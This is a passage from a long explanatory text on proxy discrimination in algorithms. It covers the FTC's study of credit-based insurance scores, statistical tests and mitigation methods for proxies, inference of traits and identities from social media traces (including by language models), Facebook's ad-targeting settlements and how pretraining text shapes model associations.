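American insurers began using credit-based insurance scores in the mid-1990s. The scores summarize a customer's credit history, including late payments and high balances, and insurers use them to predict the cost of claims. The insurers' models do not include race. In 2003 Congress ordered a study of the scores, partly to find out whether they were acting as a proxy for race. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, carried out the part on car insurance and reported the results in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007).

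The FTC used race and ethnicity data from the Social Security Administration to compare scores between groups. The median African American customer was at the 23rd percentile of all scores, the median Hispanic customer at the 32nd and the median non-Hispanic white customer at the 54th. Adjusting for age, gender and neighbourhood income raised the African American and Hispanic medians only to the 27th and 37th percentiles.

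Within every racial group, customers with lower scores generally cost insurers more, so the scores did not work solely by revealing race. They could still have acted partly as a proxy for race, because average claims also differed between groups. With other risk factors held constant, but not scores, insurers paid out 48% more on African American customers than on non-Hispanic white customers for bodily injury, and 43% more for collisions. In the notation above, neither c nor d was zero.

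To measure the proxy effect, the FTC estimated how strongly the scores predicted risk with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. Without the controls, the estimated risk for collision cover was 2.03 times as high for the lowest-scoring tenth of customers as for the highest-scoring tenth. With them, it was 1.93 times as high. The FTC found no sign of a proxy effect for property damage liability, which pays for damage to other people's property. The table shows how using scores changed each group's average predicted risk across the main types of cover.

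| Group | Change, scores weighted without controls | Change, scores weighted with controls |
|---|---|---|
| African American | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic white | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asian | −4.9% | −4.8% |

About a tenth of the increase for African Americans, and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics, therefore came from scores acting as proxies for race, ethnicity or neighbourhood income. Ordinary insurance variables also had proxy effects. The time a customer had spent with the same insurer raised Hispanic customers' predicted risk by 2.4% without the controls and 1.9% with them.

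The FTC also built its own scores from 15 credit variables. When it added the controls to the model-building process, 13 of the 15 variables stayed the same. None of its attempts produced a score that narrowed the differences between racial and ethnic groups and still predicted risk as well.

Consumer and civil rights organizations rejected the study. They complained that the FTC had found no explanation for the link between credit and claims. If insurers don't have to explain such a link, the Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued, they could set prices by any characteristic, even hair color. The groups also objected to the FTC's reliance on industry data. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, they compared it to studying the health effects of tobacco with data selected by tobacco companies. The FTC checked its own score against separate claims records for people outside the sample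 used to build it, but those people came from the same database.

The complaint about the missing explanation has merit. The FTC's test shows that most of the scores' predictive power did not come from race itself, but it does not show where that power came from. The FTC concluded that it had too little evidence to judge between the proposed explanations. It had income data only for neighbourhoods, so the scores may also have been a proxy for something like household savings.

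The study also has an unrecorded cause similar to night work. Under comprehensive cover, which includes theft, payouts were 63% higher for African American customers. The FTC advised caution about this figure because the study's measure of local risk was based on accident claims and predicted theft poorly. African Americans were also much more likely to have a car stolen, so some of the apparent effect of race was probably due to where people parked.

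### How weak features become a strong proxy

A single feature such as schooling may be only weak evidence of a person's group, but models often use hundreds of features. Suppose half the workers belong to a minority and the files contain yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with pay. For each feature, 60% of minority workers and 40% of majority workers have a "yes", and the answers are independent within each group. By Bayes' rule, every "yes" multiplies the odds that a worker belongs to the minority by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every "no" divides them by 1.5. For a worker with 15 "yes" and 10 "no" answers, the odds of belonging to the minority are 1.5⁵, or nearly 8 to 1.

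| Number of features | Workers whose group the features identify correctly | Share of a pay penalty that survives deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 25 | 85% | 51% |
| 101 | 98% | 81% |

The last column is the R² from the pay example, which equals n/(n + 24) for n such features. With 101 features, a linear model trained on pay that included a penalty of 500 would still predict about 400 less for minority workers on average, although no single feature has a correlation above 0.2 with group. Real features overlap, so each adds less than an independent feature would. But a few may split the groups far more sharply than 60 to 40, and records of likes and clicks can supply thousands of features.

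An auditor can test whether the other features reveal a protected attribute by training a classifier to predict the attribute from them and trying it on people held back from training. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random member of the group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, obtained an AUC of 0.59 when they predicted gender from about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science. The clues were weak, such as the applicant's country, since the share of women varied between countries.

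A low AUC is less reassuring when the classifier is weak. For example, if group depends on the product of two features, a classifier that only adds up features may miss this relationship, while a more flexible model could find and use it.

### Capacity, use and effect

A high AUC does not prove discrimination either, because a model may not use the revealing features or may need them for another purpose. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares proposed definitions and breaks them into elements. The main ones are below, each with a test an auditor could run.

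| Element | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Can the feature predict the protected attribute? | Train a classifier to predict the attribute |
| Use | Does the feature affect the model's output? | Change the feature alone and run the model again |
| Impact | Do decisions differ between groups? | Compare the groups' rates |
| Consequence | Does using the feature cause that difference? | Give everyone the average value of the feature and compare the rates again |
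| Substitution | Does the model use the feature because the attribute is absent? | Add the attribute, retrain, and see whether the feature's weight falls |

Capacity alone is a very weak standard. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is associated with race, but there is an obvious medical reason to use it in a model that predicts sickle-cell disease. Capacity also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. He asks which of these populations should count for a hiring program that is sold everywhere but used mostly in Atlanta.

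The surnames and birthplaces in the St George's program had capacity, use and impact. So did the insurance scores, but when the FTC ran the comparison that tests for substitution, it found that only a small part of the scores' weight depended on race being left out.

That test has a weakness when two features always have the same value. If each predicts the outcome perfectly, ridge regression, a common method, gives a feature a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when the other is included. Whichever feature an auditor starts with will look like a proxy for the other, and the auditor can only tell which one matters from knowledge of the subject.

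Tschantz concludes that no single definition of a proxy is correct and that nearly every interesting feature is at least a weak proxy for something sensitive. A strict ban on proxies would therefore forbid almost all classification. The elements are more useful for deciding which features an auditor should examine first. The strongest candidates are features whose use demonstrably causes a large difference in outcomes.

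### What deletion has achieved in tests

The effect of deleting the attribute varies, as the formula would suggest. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records for predicting income, and found that this barely changed the disparity between men and women or the models' accuracy.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested deletion in four policy settings. Deletion somewhat reduced disparities in models for school crowdfunding and student outcomes, though the student-outcome models also became less precise. It made no difference in a housing-safety model and made a model of inmates' mental health slightly less fair on average.

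*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that deleting protected attributes outperformed methods that explicitly enforce fairness. However, the data were synthetic, and the paper suggests that protected attributes may have been more weakly linked to legitimate features than in real lending. Deletion should work well when that link is weak (a low R²).

### Removing the proxies too

If proxies undo deletion, one response is to delete them too. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this "suppression", removing any feature highly correlated with the attribute. Suppression fails against the 101 weak features because none of them would exceed a reasonable correlation threshold. It can also discard legitimate information. In the pay example, the proxy is schooling itself, and without it the model would predict 2,050 for everyone.

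A less drastic method keeps the features but removes their relation to the attribute. Lum and Johndrow (2016), in *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, used records from Broward County, Florida, that show whether defendants were re-arrested within two years. For each feature, they found a defendant's rank within their own racial group and substituted the value at that rank among all defendants. Because a combination of features can reveal race, they adjusted each feature in turn for race and for the features already converted.

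A model trained on the original data without race predicted much higher risks for Black defendants. After the conversion, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across racial groups, and the AUC for predicting re-arrest was 0.72, compared with 0.71 before. Making the predictions fairer did not lower the AUC, although this AUC is based on arrests rather than crimes.

This method still uses the attribute, since computing a person's rank within their group requires knowing the group. The linear version subtracts from each feature the part that the attribute explains. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) analyses how much predictive power is lost by doing this. In the pay example, the linear version would measure schooling relative to the average for the worker's group. The groups' average predictions would then be equal, but the model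 would predict pay of 1,917 for a minority worker with 8 years of schooling and 1,536 for a majority worker with the same schooling. It would explain 44% of the variation in past pay, down from 85%.

A third variant is possible with neural networks, which turn each input into an internal set of numbers called a representation. A developer can train the network so that the representation does not reveal the group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show that if the representation reveals nothing about the group, the model is guaranteed to have demographic parity, with all its drawbacks. If the true rates of positive cases in two groups are π₀ and π₁, the two groups' error rates under any model with demographic parity add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|. In the trial of 200 applicants, where 60% of the men and 50% of the women were qualified,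 they would add up to at least 10 percentage points.

Parikh and colleagues also tested a version that removes group information only among people with the same label. This version is meant to achieve equalized odds, which extends equal opportunity by also requiring equal error rates among negative cases. The table shows one of their comparisons on the Adult data.

| Model | AUC for income | Gap in demographic parity | Gap in equalized odds |
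|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Group information removed | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Group information removed within each label | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Removing all group information made the model less accurate and its errors more unequal. Removing it within each label worked much better, but this method assumes the labels are right. With labels like those at St George's, it would align suitable minority applicants whom the panel had rejected with unsuitable applicants from the majority. Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information accurately. They suspect some of the benefits reported in earlier studies came from this inaccuracy.

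### Using the attribute only in training

Žliobaitė proposes keeping the protected attribute during training instead of deleting it, so that the model estimates its effect separately and the other coefficients are correct. The developer then replaces the attribute's term with the same constant for everyone. In the pay example, training recovers 1,000 + 100 × years, minus 500 for minority workers. The final model is 1,000 + 100 × years, minus the same constant for all workers.

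The constant depends on which workers are judged to have been paid correctly in the past. It is zero if majority workers were and 500 if minority workers were. Žliobaitė suggests the average over all workers, 150 here, which leaves the firm's total wage bill unchanged and pays everyone with 8 years of schooling 1,650. The FTC's figures with controls come from much the same procedure applied to the insurance scores, which reduced the increase in African American customers' predicted risk only from 10% to 8.9%.

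Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, extend the idea to classifiers. Their standard requires that people who differ only in the protected attribute receive the same result. It also requires that the model rank members of the same group in the same order as the most accurate model trained with the attribute. A reversal would be a sign that some feature had begun to stand in for the attribute. Their method meets this standard if the attribute's effect is separable from that of the other features, as in the pay rule. The method gives up calibration, so the share of positive cases among people given a 70% probability may not be 70%. This makes sense when the labels reflect prejudice, but it introduces errors when they are right.

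The method works only if the prejudice has the form built into the model. If managers had undervalued minority workers' schooling as well as deducting 500, a single constant could not correct both. If schools had excluded minority pupils, the final model would still put them at a disadvantage for having less schooling. And if the 500 was the night supplement, the method would remove a legitimate difference in pay.

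Lipton and colleagues criticize a different use of the attribute, in which the developer uses it during training to make the model select both groups at similar rates, but withholds it afterwards. The model then has to infer each person's group from other information. In their simulated hiring data, past employers had considered only work experience. Men tended to have more experience, and women tended to have longer hair. The constrained model nearly equalized the hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with too little, and accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

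The effect was milder in the admissions data, where the researchers had changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected" to simulate prejudice. The constraint changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, 5 of them women. Žliobaitė's procedure would give hair length no weight, because hair has no effect on hiring once the regression accounts for sex and experience. The objection is to demanding equal results from a model that lacks the attribute, not to training with the attribute as such.

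### Causal criteria

Correlation cannot distinguish a feature that carries the influence of race from one that merely happens to vary with it. Some researchers therefore define discrimination by cause and effect. They begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which. Kilbertus and colleagues, whose 2017 definitions Tschantz examines, call a variable V a possible proxy if it lies downstream of the protected attribute, and say that a model discriminates by proxy if

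P(Ŷ = 1 | do(V = v)) ≠ P(Ŷ = 1 | do(V = v′))

for some values v and v′. The expression do(V = v) means setting V to v by intervention, which differs from observing it. Knowing that people live in a certain postal district says something about their income, whereas entering that district on a randomly chosen form does not.

Tschantz points out that a model can use a proxy and still pass if the proxy also influences another feature that cancels its effect. Tschantz also objects that requiring the attribute to cause the proxy excludes plausible cases. For example, an employer that wants to avoid high health costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low costs, but neither causes the other. Ghili and colleagues add that this line of work analyses cases where the causal relations among all the features are known, which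 is rarely true of a real dataset.

In the pay example, changing a worker's schooling from 8 to 16 years raises the prediction by 1,000. Under the criterion, the model discriminates if schooling counts as a proxy but passes if it counts as a qualification, even though 25 of the 125 added for each year comes from the old penalty. The criterion does require a developer to state which influences are acceptable, which the other methods leave implicit. But it detects only whether schooling has an effect, so it misses the fault in this model, which is the size of that effect.

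### The case for keeping the attribute

Lipton and colleagues argue that a developer who wants more equal results should use the protected attribute openly, by setting a different cut-off for each group. They prove that, given accurate probabilities, this method loses the least accuracy for any required ratio of selection rates. It also preserves the ranking within each group and can avoid rejecting anyone in the disadvantaged group whom the original model would have accepted. On the admissions data, separate cut-offs made women's admission rate equal to men's, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the constrained model.

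The objection is that two people with the same features then receive different decisions because of their sex or race. Lipton and colleagues accept that this may itself be discrimination in some cases. Anyone who believes the labels were prejudiced can reply that equal scores do not mean equal merit. The reply is weaker if the difference comes from a legitimate cause that was not recorded.

Deletion can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Hinsch points out that women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but pay the same for insurance where the law requires prices to ignore gender. Including gender might also raise women's credit scores, although Hinsch calls the evidence inconclusive. He also argues that lists of protected attributes reflect which groups suffered most in the past, which does not explain why a particular use of an attribute is wrong.

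The strongest reason to keep the attribute is that without it, a developer cannot estimate the penalty c, test the other features for proxies or compare error rates between groups. This holds even if the developer never uses the attribute in decisions. Whether the developer may lawfully hold such data is a separate question.

A firm that never collected the attribute might infer it from other data, but *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that fairness toward inferred groups does not guarantee fairness toward the real ones. Suppose four postal districts of equal size are 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% minority, and an auditor assigns everyone to the larger group in their district. If a lender approves everyone in the 60% and 10% districts and no one elsewhere, it approves half of each inferred group, but 35% of actual minority applicants and 65% of the rest.

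## What do social media traces reveal about the people behind them?

A model can work out which group a person belongs to from hundreds of weak features, and online activity can supply them. A digital trace is a record that a person leaves by using an online service, such as a post, a like, a follow or a click. Researchers use traces to study political opinion and mental health, and companies use them to decide who sees an advertisement. Traces can describe one person in great detail and still represent the population poorly, because people choose which services to join and what to do there.

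### How traces differ from surveys and official records

Researchers who use social media traces depend on what users decide to record and on the company that runs the platform, which decides what users can do and how much outsiders may collect. In a survey, the researcher decides whom to ask and what to ask them. Traces also lack the coverage of official records, such as tax files, which include nearly everyone an institution deals with. *Social Data* (2019), a review of research that relies on traces, sorts the resulting distortions by cause.

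| Source of distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Who joins | Men and city dwellers were over-represented on Twitter, and women on Pinterest |
| What users report | About 75% of check-ins on Foursquare, which made a game of reporting one's location, did not match users' real movements |
| What users write about | African Americans were more likely than others to use the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter |
| How users connect | A network of declared friendships was much denser than a network of actual interactions |
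| Platform design | When Facebook shrank the box for replies, users wrote shorter replies, and more of them |
| Social norms | Users were more willing to check in at a restaurant than at a doctor's office |
| Time | Users later deleted about 2.4% of the tweets from one week in 2013 |
| Accounts that are not individuals | In one study, organizations produced over 60% of the content |
| Access | Many researchers relied on a feed of at most 1% of tweets, which differed statistically from the full stream |

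A small share of users also produces most of the data. *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media* (Wang and Singh, 2023) cites a finding that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets from that group. On average, each of these heavy users therefore counts as much in a dataset of tweets as 36 of the others.

Reweighting can reduce some of these distortions, but collecting more posts does not remove any of them. Suppose 70% of a platform's users are under 40, compared with half of all adults, and that 60% of the younger users and 40% of the older ones support a new law. A simple count of users puts support at 54%. Weighting each age group by its share of the adult population lowers the estimate to 50%. This correction assumes that older users hold the same views as older people who never joined. It also requires the researcher to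 know each user's age. According to Wang and Singh, Facebook requires a gender and a birth date to open an account, while LinkedIn requires neither. Researchers who lack such information often infer it from the traces.

### What Facebook likes reveal

The best-known test of such inference used Facebook likes, which users give to pages, photos, products and other things. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality. They had given an average of 170 likes each.

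The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 liked items, with a 1 where the person had liked the item and a 0 elsewhere. They then used singular value decomposition, which summarizes a large table with a small number of weighted combinations of its columns. This left 100 scores per person, or 30 for traits with little data. They trained a regression to predict each trait from these scores and tested it on people left out of the training.

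| Trait | AUC | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | Researchers' inspection of profile photos |
| Male or female | 0.93 | Facebook profile |
| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | "Interested in" field of the profile |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | Facebook profile |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | Facebook profile |
| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | "Interested in" field of the profile |
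| Parents still together when the user turned 21 | 0.60 | Online survey |

Hardly any of this accuracy came from obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The model relied mainly on popular items that were each only slightly informative, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Some useful likes had no apparent connection to the trait. Liking "Curly Fries", for example, was among the best predictors of a high score on an intelligence test. Users therefore cannot keep a trait private just by avoiding pages about it.

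An AUC of 0.88 means that the model ranks the gay man higher in 88% of random pairs of one gay and one straight man, not that it classifies 88% of men correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labeled gay, so a program that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time.

If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for gay and straight men, an AUC of 0.88 means that a cut-off low enough to find half of the gay men would also flag about 5% of the straight men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about 22 gay men and 46 straight men. About two-thirds of those flagged would therefore be wrongly identified as gay, which could put them in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's freedom or life.

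The sample has the weaknesses described above. The volunteers had an average age of 25.6, and 62% were women. For race, the model learned to predict how the researchers had classified a person's photo, which may differ from how that person identifies. Personality was harder to predict than race or sex. The highest correlation between predicted and measured personality was 0.43, for openness to experience. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found similar correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits.

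### What language models infer from posts

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people with known traits to train their model. A language model can make similar guesses from a written instruction because it has already learned how different people write. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the comment histories of 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex in a label beside their username. The researchers first removed comments that disclosed either trait directly. Their system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right about sex for 88.5% of users and about age for 80.8%, counting an age range as right if it contained the true age. A simpler method that gave the model a user's whole history at once was right 92% of the time overall, but failed for seven users whose histories were too long.

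Much of the information about each user came from a small part of their comment history. The system cited a median of about 3% of a user's comments as evidence. GPT-4o could infer the trait from the cited comments alone in 52% of cases, compared with 7.5% for an equal number of random comments. Users could therefore make themselves harder to profile by rewriting a few posts, though finding the right ones would take the same kind of analysis that an attacker performs.

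*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even lightweight classifiers could often predict gender and age from Reddit comments better than a naive guess, though personality was harder to predict. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), models that could browse the web guessed demographics even for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a profile picture.

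A single ordinary post reveals far less about its author than a history of posts does. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to infer the author's traits from one tweet at a time, using 10,000 tweets by 1,000 people who had reported their traits in a survey. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused. Claude was right about race 79% of the time, no better than answering "white" every time, since 79% of the authors were white. It correctly identified the race of 96% of the white authors but only 17% of the Black authors and 22% of the Hispanic authors. Claude predicted gender (69% compared with 54%) and ideology (35% compared with 31%) somewhat better than always giving the most common answer would, but not any of the other six traits.

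Yet the same models treated groups unequally when Pagan and colleagues asked them to recommend ten tweets from each batch of 100. Given only the text, all three models under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and on average they over-represented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 points. A likely reason is that the models favored tweets about news and social issues, which made up 49% of tweets by the oldest authors and 15% of tweets by the youngest. Giving the models each author's race, age and other traits changed the recommendations little. So when groups write about different topics, a recommender can disadvantage a group even if it cannot identify the group's members.

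Models can also identify individual authors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single recent Reddit comment and asked for the author's username. The models had no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right user for 31% of comments. The share rose to 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the previous year. It was 79% in a forum for C++ programmers but 13% in one for questions about anthropology. When the model reported at least 25% confidence in its answer, it was right 87% of the time across the public datasets.

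These results are compatible with the weak guesses about race. Desai and colleagues found that a model's success at identifying an author depends on how much of that author's writing it has probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, named none of the Reddit users who had not previously been active in the forum. The people in the Twitter study had a median of 133 followers, and their tweets averaged only 92 characters. But removing usernames from a dataset of posts no longer makes prolific writers anonymous, and deleting the posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

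A username may still hide a person's legal identity, but that protection is also weakening. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and asked a model with web search to identify them. It correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users were not trying to hide, and the researchers say their profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

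### Facebook's advertising audiences

Advertisers have long used traces to reach people without asking who they are. With Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool, an advertiser uploaded a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. The advertiser chose the size of the new audience, from 1% to 10% of a country's population.

A landlord with mostly white tenants could reach mostly white people this way. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads and settled in March 2019. For housing, credit and job ads, Facebook agreed that the tool would no longer use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, zip code or the "interested in" field. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook named the new version Special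 Ad Audiences and said it would select people by "similarities in online behavior and activity".

This was an unusually public test of deletion, the approach examined in the previous section. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools using source audiences of 10,000 people, drawn from public voter records, with a known mix of sexes or ages. They gave each list to both tools and ran the same ad for Google's search engine to the resulting audiences. When the source audience was all men, the people the ad reached were over 99% male with the old tool and over 95% male with the new one. When it was all women, they were 96% female with the old tool and 91% female with the new one. Lists of voters aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 with both tools.

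Facebook did not report the race of the people an ad reached, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people an ad could reach. They took an audience, excluded a separate list of up to 900,000 North Carolina voters of one race, and noted how far the estimate fell. They used the drop to calculate what share of the listed voters were in the audience.

| Source audience | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
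|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 10,000 Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 white voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 white voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this comparison, the ratio between the two groups was even more skewed for the new tool than for the old one. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 fresh lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller. The method covers only voters of known race, and most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so the result for race is less certain than the results for sex and age. The pattern for political party was similar but weaker.

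Sapiezynski and colleagues also posed as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They generated 12.4 million possible addresses ending in "@fb.com", about 11,000 of which matched Facebook employees' accounts, and used the new tool to build an audience from them. When they showed a job ad to this audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking its agreement. Online behaviour contained enough information about age and sex to make up for the missing fields.

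Another skew arose after the tool had chosen an audience, so even a neutral tool would not have prevented it. Facebook's delivery system decides which members of an audience see an ad, partly by estimating how relevant the ad is to them. With the same roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men.

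In a 2022 case that addressed both stages, the US Justice Department alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, chose who saw housing ads with algorithms that relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The case was the department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law. In a settlement that June, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to remove targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. According to the Justice Department, Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time.

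Meta also had to build a Variance Reduction System to correct the delivery of housing ads. According to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*, the system compares the people eligible to see an ad with those who see it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity, and reduces the difference. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on compliance targets in January 2023. Retail Dive reports that they chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to check the results, and the Justice Department said that court oversight would continue through June 27, 2026.

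In 2019, Facebook first tried to achieve fairness by withholding protected attributes from a model. Meta now estimates one of those attributes so that it can measure and correct the outcome. The correction matches an ad's audience to the eligible audience, so if the eligible audience is mostly white, the ad will still reach mostly white people.

### Correcting a model with inferred gender

Wang and Singh tested whether researchers outside the platforms could make a similar correction. They used two surveys whose respondents had agreed to let researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. For the first survey, models predicted gun ownership from a person's tweets, biography and account statistics. For the second, they predicted willingness to take a Covid-19 vaccine. The models never received gender, which Wang and Singh call a hidden sensitive feature.

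The researchers measured bias by the ratio between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, as in the four-fifths guideline. They then resampled the training data until gender and answer were nearly independent, removing people from over-represented combinations of the two and duplicating people from under-represented ones. They did this once with the gender each person had reported and again with the gender an existing model inferred from the person's account.

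| | Gun ownership | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 541 | 473 |
| Accuracy of the best model | 72% | 70% |
| Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the best gender inference | 81% | 79% |
| Ratio between men and women before correction | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Ratio after correction with inferred gender | about 0.83 | about 0.78 |

Correcting with inferred gender worked fairly well, although the ratio in the vaccine study stayed just below four-fifths. For gun ownership, correcting with reported gender gave a better ratio of 0.89. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in each study. Wang and Singh also found that the features that best predicted gun ownership or vaccine willingness overlapped about half as much with those that best predicted gender after the correction.

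The evidence is weaker than it appears from these figures. The gun model was barely more accurate than answering "no" for everyone, and the vaccine model was less accurate than always answering "yes", so the two-point loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy a useful model would lose after correction. The samples were also small. Each test of the gun model involved about 108 people, and in groups of that size chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 7 percentage points between men and women, compared with the 12.7-point gap found before correction.

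Equal rates may also be the wrong target, as in the hiring example. In the gun survey, 27% of the women and 32% of the men owned a gun, a ratio of 0.84, so pushing the ratio of predicted rates to 0.89 means predicting a smaller difference than the real one. The case for equal rates is stronger when a prediction determines who gets a benefit, such as seeing an ad for an apartment, than when it describes a fact about someone.

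### The objection to inferring attributes

Critics of this approach object that it invades privacy and misclassifies people. To find out whether a model treats gay users fairly, a company would first have to estimate who is gay, including users who have told nobody. The company could then sell those estimates, lose them in a data breach or have to give them to a government. Wrong estimates carry the same dangers for the people they describe. Wang and Singh's gender models also assign everyone to one of two genders and so misclassify every non-binary user.

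Misclassification can also undermine the correction. Suppose a platform has 900 majority users and 100 minority users, and its classifier correctly labels 96% of the majority and 17% of the minority, the rates at which Claude recognized white and Black authors. It labels 53 people as minority, but only 17 of them are. Suppose an ad reaches 50% of the majority and 20% of the minority. It then reaches 47% of the people labeled majority and 40% of those labeled minority. The platform would see a gap of 7 points instead of 30, and any help it gave to the group labeled minority would go mostly to people in the majority.

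Part of this problem has a mathematical solution. Let q₁ be the share of true minority members among people labeled minority, and q₀ their share among people labeled majority. If the classifier's errors have nothing to do with who receives the ad, then

measured gap = true gap × (q₁ − q₀).

In the example, q₁ is 0.32 and q₀ is 0.09, so dividing the 7 points by their difference, 0.23, gives the true gap of 30. The platform can estimate q₁ and q₀ from a small sample of users who volunteer their race, and need not keep a label for anyone else. This answers much of the objection when the aim is to measure a disparity, but it does not help with a correction that treats each person according to an inferred group, such as Wang and Singh's resampling. They acknowledge earlier researchers' warning that only very accurate inferences are suitable for this purpose. They chose gender because they considered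 it easy to infer, but their best model was wrong about roughly one person in five.

The formula's assumption may also fail on social media. Pagan and colleagues point out that a classifier may infer an author's group from the same wording that leads a recommender to rank the post high or low. The classifier's errors then depend on the outcome, and the formula gives the wrong answer. Pagan and colleagues avoided this by using self-reported traits, which also meets the objection about privacy. But volunteers are not a random sample either. In Wang and Singh's vaccine survey, only 689 of 9,544 respondents agreed to link their answers to a Twitter account, although many of the others may not have had one.

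## What do language models take from web and social media text?

Developers also use posts and web pages to train language models. In the first stage, called pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They usually adjust it afterwards with a smaller set of examples and human ratings. Nobody has to label the text for pretraining, because the correct answer to each prediction is the word that comes next in the text.

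### How prediction produces associations

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 900 of them and "he" in 100. If p is the probability that the model gives to "she", training reduces the average penalty

L(p) = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.9. The model's probability therefore matches the frequency in the text, whatever caused that frequency. The same calculation applies to sentences that pair a nationality with an insult.

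Most sentences a model has to continue are new to it, so it relies on patterns from similar sentences. It represents words and phrases as lists of numbers, and those that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. If many writers mock a dialect, the model can link the dialect's grammar to the mockery even if no sentence mentions race.

Text can also misrepresent how common things are, because writers tend to mention what they find unusual. If 20% of surgeons were women, and writers mentioned a surgeon's sex half the time for women and a tenth of the time for men, women would make up 56% of the surgeons whose sex appears in the text.

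### Whose pages enter the text

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit organization that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for Mozilla, quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer as saying that the archive contains only a very small share of the web, not all of it as is commonly claimed. Common Crawl notes on its blog that 64% of the 47 language models in the report used a filtered version of the archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020.

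Links determine which sites the crawler visits most often. It gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality,

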